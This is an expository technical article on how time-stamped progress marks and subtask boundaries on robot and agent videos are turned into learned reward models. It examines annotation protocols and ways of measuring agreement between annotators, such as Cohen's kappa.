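# Reliability of Time-Stamped Progress Annotations Used to Train Reward Models

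## How marks on a video become a learned reward

A time-stamped progress annotation records the moment in a video when an agent or robot moved closer to its goal or further from it. A person watches the video and places a positive mark where they see progress or a negative mark where they see regression. Developers use large collections of these marks to train reward models, neural networks that turn a recording into a running score of how well the task is going. The agent, a separate system, then learns to act in ways that raise the score. Late, missing or wrong marks therefore affect the score and, through it, the agent's behaviour.

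In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The rules of Go supply that number, but household requests have no built-in score. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request to set a cup down near someone. A hand-written reward would have to handle every phrasing of the request and every way of meeting it, ignore the colour of the cup, and define how close counts as near. People judge such things easily, so it is more practical to collect their judgements and fit a network, called a reward model, to them.

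### Comparing an episode with itself

Much of the work on learning rewards from people starts with two attempts at a task and a person who picks the better one. The statistics behind it go back to a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry. Each attempt has a hidden value, its utility U, and the probability that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A depends only on the difference between their utilities:

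$$\Pr(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma(U_B - U_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal utilities are equally likely to be chosen, and an option whose utility is higher by 2 has about an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network until its utilities reproduce the choices people made.

Comparing two outputs works well for text, because a language model can summarise the same article twice and a reader can compare the summaries. It works much less well for episodes, which are single recorded runs of an agent or robot. Abramson and colleagues found pairs of five-minute episodes in a simulated house hard to compare, because the room layout, conversation and tasks could differ. Starting both attempts from the same state would help, but putting back the objects a robot has moved is tedious, and long interactions diverge even from identical starts.

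They avoided this problem by comparing moments within the same episode. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark counts as a preference for the earlier one. The annotator never has to compare separate recordings, and nobody has to reset anything.

### The Playhouse study

That same 2022 study, by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, introduced this kind of annotation. It used the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house in which one player, the "setter", gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the "solver", carries them out or answers. The team first trained a solver agent by behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to imitate recordings of people in that role. It then recorded new five-minute episodes of people giving instructions to this agent.

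Annotators also saw two other kinds of episode. In some, people played both parts, which gave long stretches of competent behaviour. In others, a second person watched the agent and took over its controls when it failed, which gave mistakes followed by corrections. The mix matters because flawless runs alone would contain almost nothing to mark as regression.

The annotation interface showed the video from the solver's viewpoint, together with the dialogue. Annotators moved the mouse to scan back and forth, and clicked on individual time points to mark them positive or negative. The guidelines told them to mark a positive event when the solver completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer to completion, and a negative event when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. The guidelines gave the example "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", for which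 picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf were all positive. Picking up another object, wandering into the wrong room, leaving the duck somewhere other than the shelf, saying random words and knocking things over were all negative. For spoken tasks, annotators marked every utterance of the solver, positive if it was correct and relevant and negative otherwise. A sensible clarifying question ("The white or the red one?") counted as positive.

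These rules specify which kinds of event to mark, but not which frame. A pick-up lasts about a second, and an annotator could click when the hand touches the duck, when the hand closes, or when the duck leaves the floor.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, which matches its reported average of 14 per episode, or about one mark every 21 seconds. Most episodes had a single annotator and the average was 1.2, though the episode printed as an example had six. If the total includes every annotator's marks, each annotator made just under 12 marks per episode on average.

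A reward model trained on these marks then supplied the reward for further training of the cloned agent. The team replayed the recorded setter's instructions in the same starting layout and let the agent act freely. A drawback is that a replayed setter cannot answer questions. The agent also kept imitating people during this training, so the relevant comparison is between imitation alone and imitation plus the learned reward.

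The learned reward helped on every measure the team used. In live five-minute sessions with people, the agent trained with it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, which the team puts at 93 per cent of the human level (92 per cent elsewhere in the same paper). On "Position", a scripted task of putting one named object next to another, the agent succeeded roughly twice as often as the imitation agent, whose performance had stopped improving. It also beat a larger imitation agent, which had 165 million parameters to its 71 million. In a smaller exercise restricted to building towers, the team ran the whole cycle twice, with 55,000 episodes in the first round and another 66,000 in the second, and the second agent scored above people.

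So the marks carried a usable signal. The team trained no agent on a more carefully checked set, so we don't know how much cleaner marks would have helped. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that gains were larger for movement than for language, and that annotators may favour local judgements because they are easier to make. They add that an agent trained on those judgements may avoid a step that people often mark as a regression, even when that step is the only way to the goal.

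### From marks to utility

The training rule has the name inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, after the economists' term for choices between different times. The network receives everything the solver has seen and heard up to time t and outputs one number, the utility U at that time. For two times in the same episode, t₁ before t₂, write u₁ and u₂ for the two utilities. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on what the annotator placed between them:

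$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{only positive marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \\ -\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{only negative marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \\ C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{no marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \end{cases}$$

When only positive marks fall between two moments in the video, the loss is 0.69 if their utilities are equal, 0.13 if the later utility is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2, so training pushes the later utility up. When the marks are all negative, the two utilities swap places in the loss, and training pushes the later one down. When there are no marks, any change in utility, up or down, increases the loss by an amount that depends on the constant C. The loss excludes pairs with both positive and negative marks between them.

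For example, the instruction might be to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The annotator would place a positive mark when the solver picks up the roll at 10 seconds, a negative mark when it falls at 14 seconds, and another positive mark when it lands in the tub at 25 seconds.

| Times compared | Marks between them | Term in the loss | Pressure on the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s and 12 s | one positive | −ln σ(u₂ − u₁) | higher at 12 s than at 8 s |
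| 12 s and 16 s | one negative | −ln σ(u₁ − u₂) | lower at 16 s than at 12 s |
| 16 s and 24 s | none | C(u₂ − u₁)² | the same at both times |
| 8 s and 16 s | one positive, one negative | none | none |

The curve with the lowest loss is therefore flat between marks, with a step at each one. The rule doesn't set the size of the steps. It treats picking up the roll and delivering it the same, and five positive marks between two times produce the same loss term as one. Differences in size can only come from the network as it fits hundreds of thousands of episodes in which people marked similar events more or less consistently.

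This scheme therefore treats a silence, a stretch of video with no marks, as a sign that nothing happened. The annotator may have meant that, or may have looked away and missed a real event. Such an omission trains the model to give no reward for the event. It is unclear how strongly silences affect the learned utility, because Abramson and colleagues include the penalty in their appendix's pseudocode but give no value for C, and their main text describes training only on pairs with marks in between.

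The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over an episode, these rewards sum to the final utility minus the initial utility. Adding a constant to every utility in an episode changes neither the loss nor the reward, so it does no harm that annotators never compared one episode with another. An agent that picks up the roll, drops it and picks it up again should gain no extra reward, because the penalty for the drop cancels the reward for the first pick-up. This holds only if the model scores drops as heavily as pick-ups, which depends on annotators marking both equally reliably. Even then, the cancellation is approximate, because the agent discounts later rewards and the utility depends on the whole history of the episode, so the model may score the second pick-up differently from the first.

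The team also started the reward model from the imitation agent's weights and kept training it on imitation and on matching images to language. In about a third of the episodes, they swapped in an instruction or an utterance from elsewhere to create extra examples of behaviour that does not fit the request.

The paper also tests a model that predicts, at every time step, whether an annotator would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none, with the prediction used directly as the reward. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained only by imitation, but significantly worse than agents trained with the pairwise rule. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible explanation is that a model predicting marks step by step has to match the annotator's exact frame, whereas the pair at 8 and 12 seconds gives the same term wherever the click fell between them.

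### From boundaries to a progress curve

The Playhouse study used small agents in a simulated world, and the field has since moved to real robots that fold shirts and assemble toys over several minutes. The robot reward models of 2025 and 2026 still rely on a person to mark moments in one recording and a network to turn those marks into a score. For many of these models, though, people mark boundaries, the times when one subtask ends and the next begins, and the network learns a progress curve, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame that gives the share of the task done so far.

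In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined progress labels for folding T-shirts. Earlier models had often used elapsed time as the label, so a frame halfway through the video counted as half done. This may be good enough for a short task of fixed length. But a crumpled shirt can take a few motions to flatten or many, so the same fully flattened shirt could receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

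Their remedy begins with a written protocol that splits the task into K subtasks. Annotators watch the view from above and record the first and last frame of each subtask. From M annotated episodes the team then computes the average share of time that each subtask takes:

$$\bar{\alpha}_k = \frac{1}{M} \left( \frac{L_{1,k}}{T_1} + \frac{L_{2,k}}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{L_{M,k}}{T_M} \right)$$

Here $L_{i,k}$ is the length of subtask k in episode i, and $T_i$ is the length of the whole episode. The shares add up to 1. A frame t inside subtask k, which runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, receives the label

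$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k \, \frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}, \qquad P_{k-1} = \bar{\alpha}_1 + \dots + \bar{\alpha}_{k-1}$$

Progress at any moment is the sum of the finished subtasks' shares, plus a part of the current subtask's share proportional to the time spent on it so far.

In the larger of the two shirt datasets, the average shares were 5 per cent for grabbing the shirt from the pile, 5 per cent for moving it to the centre, 25 per cent for flattening, 55 per cent for folding and 10 per cent for putting it in the corner. The frame where flattening ends therefore always gets a progress value of 0.35, whether flattening took ten seconds or a hundred. A frame halfway through the folding gets 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625.

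The robot learns from the slope of the progress curve. Chen and colleagues score each piece of a demonstration by the progress it makes over the next 25 frames, a little under a second. Pieces that gain more than 0.01 get full weight when the robot imitates them, smaller gains get partial weight, and losses get none. If the reward model reproduces the labels, each piece of a 30-second shirt fold gains about 0.015 and gets full weight, while each piece of a 90-second fold gains about 0.005 and gets partial weight. A misplaced boundary between two subtasks lengthens one and shortens the other, which shifts the weights in both.

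With this weighting, the robot folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. When trained by plain imitation on the same 200 hours of demonstrations, it folded the flattened shirt once and the crumpled one never. With weighting by ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns from elapsed time, it succeeded 6 times on the flattened shirt and 3 times on the crumpled one. The number of trials is small, and the two reward models differ in design as well as in labels, but the result fits the complaint about elapsed time.

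The formulas don't account for lost progress. Within a subtask, the label rises at a steady rate whatever the robot does. The team discarded every episode that lacked part of the sequence and kept episodes with serious mistakes out of training, so no curve in the annotated data falls. To show the model what going backwards looks like, the team appended a few earlier frames in reverse order to its training clips. The model correctly sorted 35 of 36 robot runs into successes, partial successes and failures when trained with these reversed frames, and 30 when trained without them.

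Three successors appeared in 2026. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to many tasks in one model; people annotate about 100 robot runs once, and the model labels the later runs itself. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had people label stretches of video as progressing, regressing or stagnant, then added the labels up into a curve. In November, *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined boundaries with marked intervals of poor or failed execution, and gave every subtask an equal share, 1/K, instead of a share based on its average duration. Under that rule the half-folded shirt would be at 0.7 instead of 0.625. The choice of weights is a convention that more careful annotation cannot settle. As an alternative to human marks, *RARM* (2026) describes a model that derives its reward from a single successful demonstration, with no task-specific reward labels.

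### What an annotator can get wrong

A click in the Playhouse interface records that an event occurred, when it occurred, and whether it was progress or regression. Two annotators can disagree on any of these. Suppose both watch the solver look for the orange duck. If one clicks when the solver's hand closes on the duck and the other clicks a second later, when the duck leaves the floor, they disagree only about time. If the solver's elbow tips over a vase at the edge of the picture and one annotator marks it but the other doesn't see it, they disagree about whether an event occurred. If the solver leaves the bedroom to search the hall, one may mark progress because the search seems sensible, while the other marks regression because the solver seems to be wandering off.

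The three kinds of annotation error also do different damage. In the pairwise loss, a late click delays a step in the utility, a missed event leaves the step out, and a wrong sign inverts it. A single agreement percentage that combined all three would hide which kind needs fixing.

Protocols differ in how many of these questions they leave to the annotator. For spoken answers in the Playhouse, the utterance establishes that something happened, so the annotator mainly judges the sign. SARM's annotators work from a fixed list of subtasks in a fixed order, so they mostly judge timing, apart from spotting incomplete or botched episodes. Mao and colleagues use a protocol that fixes the stretch of video, and the annotator says only whether things got better, got worse or stayed the same.

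Whichever question is at stake, the annotators' records can be tested for agreement and for accuracy. Agreement is how closely the records of independent annotators match each other. Accuracy is how closely one annotator's record matches a trusted criterion record, such as one that experts prepared frame by frame. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If both annotators wait until the duck is in plain view before they click, they will match to the frame and both be late. If neither notices the vase, they will agree perfectly but both miss that something went wrong. Low agreement is more informative in one respect, because when two annotators contradict each other about the same event, at least one is wrong.

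Published work on these reward models includes little evidence of either accuracy or agreement. Mao and colleagues say their three labels are highly consistent across annotators, but for their study with five annotators they report speed and give no agreement figure. Cao and colleagues had two reviewers jointly assess each annotation, and 90 per cent of those made under their full protocol passed without revision. This pass rate is closer to a measure of accuracy than of agreement, but it shows only whether annotations followed the rules, and the reviewers had no independent record to check them against.

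Most of the Playhouse marks cannot be checked against those of another annotator. Episodes had 1.2 annotators on average, so at most about one in five had a second annotator, and fewer did if several had six, like the printed example. Roughly two-thirds or more of the passes through a video have no other pass to compare with. Abramson and colleagues report no agreement figure for the rest, nor a comparison with a criterion record, although the simulator's code could detect the completion of simple scripted tasks and might have supplied one.

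There is a reasonable case for annotating each episode only once. The money for a second pass over one episode could pay for a first pass over another, and random errors tend to cancel out across five million marks. However, annotating more episodes does not remove errors that most annotators share.

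## Defining progress so that two people mark the same moment

Many of the errors that annotators share come from their instructions. If the guidelines don't specify which frame counts as a pick-up, each annotator has to make up a rule, and hiring more annotators adds more rules. A written definition is a cheap remedy, and a computer-vision experiment measured how much one can help.

Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *Trespassing the Boundaries*, studied video from cameras that people wore during everyday tasks. For several actions, they collected five annotations of the start and end from people who knew only the action's name. They scored each pair of annotations by overlap, the time that both people included divided by the time that either included, so a perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.63. Another group annotated the same actions using a scheme called Rubicon Boundaries,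 which separates the phases of an action, and averaged 0.83. For two ten-second intervals, this difference corresponds to start times roughly 0.9 seconds apart instead of 2.3. The scheme helped only marginally among online crowd workers, who annotated just two actions (scanning a card and washing a cup), so annotators may need training to apply such a definition consistently.

In the published datasets that Moltisanti and colleagues examined, clips differed in what they included as part of an action, a problem that more careful clicking would not have fixed. For pouring, one dataset included picking up the container and putting it down, while another started the clip with oil already in the pan. Within a single dataset, one "cut pepper" clip lasted 3 seconds and covered one slice, and another lasted 80 seconds and covered the whole pepper.

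### One instruction, two rules

Suppose a robot arm has to put a rubber duck on a shelf. It drops the duck once, and the video shows these moments:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10.4 s | the gripper nudges the duck |
| 11.2 s | the gripper closes on the duck |
| 11.8 s | the duck leaves the table |
| 15.0 s | the duck slips out of the gripper |
| 15.4 s | the duck lands on the table |
| 19.6 s | the gripper closes on it again |
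| 20.1 s | the duck leaves the table again |
| 26.3 s | the duck touches the shelf |
| 27.0 s | the gripper opens and lets go |
| 27.5 s | the duck stops rocking |
| 28.2 s | the arm has withdrawn |

A vague rule might read: "Mark progress when the robot picks up the duck or puts it on the shelf, and regression when it makes a mistake." A precise rule takes more space:

- Pick-up (positive): the first frame in which the duck is clear of the table and only the gripper holds it up.
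- Loss (negative): the first frame in which the duck is out of the gripper and not on the shelf. The same rule covers a duck that the robot leaves on the wrong shelf, or one that later falls off the right one.
- Placement (positive): the first frame in which the duck sits still on the shelf and the gripper no longer touches it.
- Retries: mark every pick-up that follows a loss. Do not mark a grasp that fails to lift the duck.
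- Hidden events: if something blocks the view, mark the first frame that shows the new state.
- No mark: approaching or nudging the duck, pausing, adjusting the grip in mid-air, withdrawing the arm.

| Event | Vague rule | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | negative at 10.4 s, or no mark | no mark |
| First pick-up | 11.2 to 11.8 s | 11.8 s |
| Drop | 15.0 to 15.4 s | 15.0 s |
| Second pick-up | 19.6 to 20.1 s, or no mark | 20.1 s |
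| Placement | 26.3 to 28.2 s | 27.5 s |

Under the vague rule, two careful annotators can place the last mark 1.9 seconds apart, and one can make three marks while the other makes five. The precise rule produces four marks, and most of the remaining error comes from locating the right frame. It takes more work, because the annotator has to play the video forward to check that the duck stays put, then go back and mark the frame where it came to rest.

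### Choosing the frame

The placement rule could equally have used first contact with the shelf or the moment of release. All of these definitions are precise, so the choice has to depend on what people can see and how the reward model will use the mark.

The withdrawal of the hand or arm is a poor choice of moment to mark as progress. *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a dataset of people repairing electrical boards in an industrial laboratory, attributes most of its disagreements about timing to actions that end gradually, such as a hand retracting slowly after tightening a screw. In *Know-Show* (2025), two annotators re-annotated each other's clips, and their end times differed nearly twice as much as their start times (0.7 against 0.4 on average).

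Contact alone is often no better. The *ENIGMA-360* team also had six people judge, from 318 still frames, whether a hand or tool was touching an object. Their answers matched the original labels 89 per cent of the time, and the team attributes about three-quarters of the mismatches to ambiguous images, such as a soldering iron just above a board. Mei, Xu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *HINT* by having annotators divide robot videos at a stable grasp, a release or sustained contact, and not count a touch that lasts a single frame. The annotators can also consult the recorded joint positions and forces. A network trained on these labels to recognise the phase of a movement did worst on inserting a peg in a hole, which Mei and colleagues attribute to unstable contact near the boundaries between phases.

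A well-known alternative is to mark where a change begins. *Ego4D* (2021), a very large collection of video from wearable cameras, introduced the "point of no return", the frame in which an object's state starts to change, along with one frame from before the change and one from after. *Anticipating Object State Changes in Long Procedural Videos* (2024) lists the types of change in that collection, including "remove" and "deposit", which fit a pick-up and a placement well. *Action Scene Graphs for Long-Form Understanding of Egocentric Videos* (2023) built descriptions of 221 clips around the same three frames. Researchers also held a contest to predict the point-of-no-return frame, and the entry described in *Structured Video Tokens @ Ego4D PNR Temporal Localization Challenge 2022* (2022) was off by about 0.65 seconds on average, which is close to the gap between contact and release in the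 duck video.

Marking the start of a change causes problems for a reward model that sees only the video so far. At 26.3 seconds the duck touches the shelf, but the robot could still carry it away again, so a model that learns to raise its score there is rewarding an outcome that may not happen. A robot could then earn the reward by pressing the duck against the shelf and never letting go. Marking the moment the duck comes to rest delays the reward by 1.2 seconds and mostly prevents this. Mao and colleagues chose a similar rule when they had a vision-language model label towel-folding videos as a baseline. Under their rule, an action ends at the first frame where it is visibly complete and the object is temporarily stable. However, they asked for times in whole seconds, and several of the gaps in the duck video are shorter than a second.

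People can apply a rule like "the earliest frame at which this is true" quite consistently. *AskStream* (2026) tests when an AI system watching live video should ask a question or give an answer, and its annotators mark the earliest moment when each becomes appropriate. Two people redid 160 cases without seeing the original labels or each other's, and their boundaries differed by 0.18 to 0.27 seconds on average. They already knew which case they were timing, so the result doesn't show whether they would have spotted the same events unprompted.

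### Retries, partial success and undone work

"Closer to the goal" can mean that the scene looks more like the finished task, or that the robot has less work left. These usually agree, but they differ in a towel-folding video that Mao and colleagues use to demonstrate their model. Between 65 and 75 seconds, the robot adjusts the towel's edge to prepare the last fold. The adjustment is necessary, but it takes the towel further from its final rectangle, so the reference curve dips, and the model correctly predicts the dip. When the robot later learns from these scores, actions without a positive gain get no weight. The robot still folded towels successfully 99.4 per cent of the time, so scoring progress by appearance did no visible harm there, but it might on a task where the robot has to undo a lot before it can finish.

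The duck rule has the same gap. If a book blocks the shelf, the robot may have to put the duck down to move the book, and annotators would mark that as a loss under the rule. A sensible amendment would exempt objects the robot sets down to clear the way, and add a positive mark when the shelf is clear. Annotators would then have to judge the robot's plan, which is harder than judging the duck's position. They would also need to know whether they may use hindsight, because putting the duck down looks like a mistake until the robot reaches for the book.

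Steps done in the wrong order are also hard to label, since nothing falls or breaks. In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at 155 stretches of robot video that annotators had labelled as going backwards. In 121 of them, the robot dropped something or failed to place it. In the other 34, it did steps in the wrong order or did something unrelated to the task. Cao and colleagues would neither give nor subtract credit for a step taken too early. A guideline that doesn't mention order therefore leaves perhaps a fifth of the negative labels to each annotator's judgment.

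They handle retries more explicitly. In their worked example, a robot has finished six of the nine subtasks in assembling a model airplane and is inserting a screw. The screw slips after 8.3 seconds. The robot then picks up a drill, takes it to the empty hole, puts it back and returns for the screw. The annotation treats all of this, about 19 seconds, as one regressed interval. Progress on the insertion falls from 0.88 to zero and stays there until recovery begins, while the six finished subtasks keep their credit. The whole-task score falls from 6.88/9 (0.76) to 6/9 (0.67), then climbs to 7/9 when the second attempt succeeds. The frame where recovery begins, and the score starts to climb again, is harder to find than the frame where the screw slips.

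Annotators also need a rule for partial success. In their evaluation, Mei and colleagues give half credit when a robot spelling a word picks the right letter but lays it face down or in the wrong position. A fixed list of such cases is easier to apply consistently than each annotator's own sense of what seems fair.

### The protocols now in use

Asking for a number is the most demanding protocol. The annotator has to notice the event, place it in time and decide how much progress it represents, and nothing in the duck video shows whether a pick-up should count as 0.3 or 0.4. Liu and colleagues rejected percentages for this reason when they built RoboPulse++, a benchmark for testing reward models on 700 episodes. Their annotators watch each episode in full, then divide it into intervals of rising or falling progress, for a total of 2,244 across the benchmark. Moving the gripper closer to the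 target counts as rising. There is no neutral label, so annotators have to include a pause in a rising or falling interval.

The benchmark samples one frame per second and, because interval boundaries are uncertain, ignores a model's predictions on the first two and last two samples of each interval. That is reasonable for long intervals, but it removes setbacks of about four seconds or less from the test. The benchmark's 17,052 frames average fewer than eight per interval. If those are the sampled frames, the filter discards about half of them.

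The protocol of Mao and colleagues adds a "stagnant" label for waiting and idling. The stretch of video is already fixed, so annotators only have to judge whether the robot "effectively" advances or makes no "substantial" progress. Those are matters of degree, so one annotator could label the approach to the duck as progress and another could label it as stagnation, with both following the rules.

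Marking subtask boundaries, as in SARM, avoids that judgement by fixing the list of steps in advance, but it cannot record a failure inside a step. In the protocol of Cao and colleagues, annotators also mark any interval in which the robot performs badly without a physical failure (suboptimal) or loses progress because of a physical failure (regressed). A misaligned screw that the gripper still holds is suboptimal, while a dropped screw is regressed. A formula turns the boundaries and intervals into a curve that rises 20 times as fast during normal execution as during suboptimal execution within the same attempt.

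He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAP*, use milestones with a scoring guide to compare ways of controlling a robot. Annotators step through the video frame by frame, without knowing which control method they are watching, and mark when the robot first reaches each milestone. For a task with four flowers, each flower released in the vase is worth 25 per cent. Release is a good event to mark because it is easy to see and the score follows from it. But annotators may also give intermediate scores for the quality of the result, which brings back some of the problems with numerical scores. The curve keeps the best score so far, so it does not drop if a flower falls out again. That suits a comparison of how much each method achieved, but a reward model trained on such curves would have no examples of lost progress.

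The protocols would record the dropped duck quite differently:

| Protocol | Record of the drop at 15.0 s | Meaning of a stretch with no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative marks | one negative mark | nothing changed |
| Numerical scores | a lower score, by an amount the annotator chooses | no new judgement |
| Subtask boundaries | none; the current subtask lasts longer | steady progress |
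| Progressing, regressing or stagnant | "regressing" for the stretch with the drop | cannot occur |
| Rising or falling intervals | a falling interval | cannot occur |
| Milestones with a scoring guide | none; the best score stands | no new milestone |
| Boundaries and action quality | a regressed interval until recovery begins | normal progress |

If an annotator looks away for ten seconds, the Playhouse annotations record no change, but annotations of boundaries or action quality record ten seconds of normal progress, whatever the robot was doing. Guidelines should therefore state what it means when an annotator marks nothing, and might also include an explicit label for "I looked and nothing changed". *Anticipating Object State Changes in Long Procedural Videos* added such a label, "no object state change", to the *Ego4D* categories.

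### What the interface studies measured

Cao and colleagues compared four annotation protocols on 100 robot episodes and report a 90 per cent pass rate for their full protocol. Twelve annotators each produced one annotation per episode, and two reviewers checked each annotation against the protocol used to make it.

| What annotators supplied | Share accepted | Minutes of work per minute of video (mean ± standard deviation) |
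|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 0.76 | 2.6 ± 0.6 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 0.96 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Action-quality intervals only | 0.90 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| Boundaries and action quality | 0.90 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |

Numerical scores did worst on both measures, and about a quarter of them needed revision. Marking only boundaries did best, but it is also the easiest task for the annotator. Recording failures within subtasks as well as boundaries added 0.4 minutes of work per minute of video and lowered acceptance by six percentage points, which seems worthwhile if the robot fails often.

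A vague protocol can produce a 100 per cent acceptance rate even when annotators disagree, because it allows different times for the same event. Under the vague duck rule, reviewers could accept placement marks at both 26.3 and 28.2 seconds, a disagreement of 1.9 seconds. A stricter rule could lower the acceptance rate while improving agreement. The reviewers also worked jointly, so their verdicts can't be compared with each other.

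*Event-STVG* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in long videos, reports a pass-or-fail audit of finished items but explains that the audit can't measure agreement because nobody annotates the times again. It measures agreement separately, using 355 pairs of soccer video annotations with an average overlap of 0.90. Cao and colleagues could have measured agreement too, since twelve people annotating the same episodes should have left several records of each one to compare, but their paper reports no such comparison.

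In the speed study by Mao and colleagues, an annotator completed 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the three labels, compared with 100 when marking subtask boundaries. The paper claims high consistency but gives no agreement coefficient, and comparing how smooth the resulting curves look cannot replace one. The claim may well be true, since three options leave less room for disagreement than a continuous scale.

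The speed result doesn't generalise easily either. In the study by Cao and colleagues, boundaries were faster to annotate than anything else, including the quality of execution. The tasks, units of work and required precision all differed, so a project that wants to know which protocol is quicker should time both on its own videos.

### Ambiguous boundaries in computer vision

Inconsistent boundaries also affect the models that learn from them. Moltisanti and colleagues trained action recognisers on the original clips, then tested them on clips whose start and end they had moved by up to two seconds, keeping an overlap of at least 0.5. A neural network's accuracy fell from 93.5 to 83.8 per cent on the most consistently labelled dataset, and from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent on the least consistent one. They warn against taking the smaller drop for robustness, because moving labels a little further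 makes no systematic difference when they are already scattered. A developer who shifts the marks in a messy dataset and sees no effect could therefore be wrong to conclude that timing doesn't matter. When the team re-annotated one dataset under their own scheme, accuracy rose by about 4 per cent. These were recognisers from 2017, and the percentages can't be assumed to hold for reward models.

Similar inconsistencies have turned up since. *LLM-powered Query Expansion for Enhancing Boundary Prediction in Language-driven Action Localization* (2025) reports that in Charades-STA, a widely used dataset, "close the door" sometimes starts when the person reaches for the door and sometimes when they begin to pull it. The paper uses a language model to describe what the start looks like, so that similar requests get the same starting point. In effect, this defines the event after annotation is finished.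 Annotators can disagree even about physical impacts in films. For *HAPACT* (2026), they labelled ten shared impact moments and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Ten moments are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that even a collision may need an explicit definition.

Some newer datasets combine written criteria with repeated annotation. *A New Multi-Domain Benchmark for Micro-Action Recognition and Detection* (2026) gives its annotators a manual with boundary criteria for each type of movement, and two people label every video. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a set of detailed kitchen recordings, uses at least three annotators per action and adds more until they agree well enough. Both then merge annotations that agree well, partly to avoid intervals that are too tight. Merging is sensible for recognising actions, but a merged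 interval runs from the earliest start to the latest end, so progress marks taken from the end of the interval would be systematically late.

High agreement can also come from giving annotators the same preliminary labels. The *ENIGMA-360* annotators reached an average overlap of 0.90 on 26 videos, which the team credits mainly to preliminary labels from the participants' headset logs. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous video events, agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 when an AI system suggested labels first. The assisted annotators stayed as close to the group consensus as the unassisted ones, though that consensus could still be wrong.

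Definitions can also use the robot's logs. If a rule defines release as the moment the log records the gripper opening, every annotator will have the same starting frame. But they will all mark the release too early whenever the object sticks to one of the gripper's fingers.

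## Measuring agreement on marked moments

However precise the rule, two people working independently will place some marks at slightly different times, and some marks will have no counterpart at all. Suppose annotators A and B both mark the same 300-second episode without seeing each other's work:

| A's mark | B's mark | B's time minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 s, positive | 14 s, positive | +2 s |
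| 47 s, positive | 49 s, positive | +2 s |
| 95 s, positive | 101 s, positive | +6 s |
| 140 s, negative | none | |
| 160 s, positive | 163 s, positive | +3 s |
| 210 s, positive | 211 s, negative | +1 s |
| 288 s, positive | 287 s, positive | −1 s |

A and B seem to have noticed six of the same events, mostly a second or two apart. They contradict each other about what happened at 210 seconds, and only A marked anything near 140 seconds. A good measure of agreement would capture all these similarities and differences, none of which the most obvious measure detects.

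### Why second-by-second comparison fails

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of seconds that both annotators marked or both left blank. In the 300-second episode, A marked seven seconds and B marked six, with none in common. They differ on 13 seconds and agree on 287, so their raw agreement is 95.7 per cent.

An annotator who marked nothing would agree with A on 293 of the 300 seconds, or 97.7 per cent, which is more than B does. Using smaller units also raises agreement. If the same marks were compared in tenths of a second, A and B would agree 99.6 per cent of the time.

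The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, if each annotator had scattered the same number of marks at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. For A and B, ignoring the signs of the marks,

$$p_e = \frac{7}{300} \cdot \frac{6}{300} + \frac{293}{300} \cdot \frac{294}{300} = 0.9576, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.9567 - 0.9576}{1 - 0.9576} \approx -0.02$$

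The sleeping annotator gets a kappa of exactly 0, which again beats B.

Raw agreement is high because both annotators leave most of the video blank. Kappa corrects for this, but it still requires the marks to fall in the same second. If annotator A clicks at 12 seconds and annotator B at 14, this counts as two disagreements, as if each had seen something the other missed.

Kappa is still useful for rare events, where a high percentage of agreement can mean little. In *EasyDIAg* (Holle and Rein, 2015), two trained raters classified hand movements on video. For the rarest of six categories, a shift in position, the raters agreed 97 per cent of the time, but chance alone would have given 92 per cent, so kappa was about 0.61. Of 32 gesture studies that Holle and Rein sampled, 15 reported only raw agreement, without this correction, and three didn't address agreement at all.

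A kappa value is hard to interpret on its own. Esselink, Oomen and Roelofsen (2024), in *Evaluating Inter-Annotator Agreement for Non-Manual Markers in Sign Languages*, object to the popular scale that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", because kappa also depends on how common each label is, how many labels there are, and whether one annotator uses a label more than the other. They mainly use kappa to compare one version of their guidelines with the next. They also distinguish poses, which an annotator can recognise in a single frame, from movements such as a nod, which require a sequence of frames. Picking up a duck is a movement, so comparing whole events is better than comparing separate frames.

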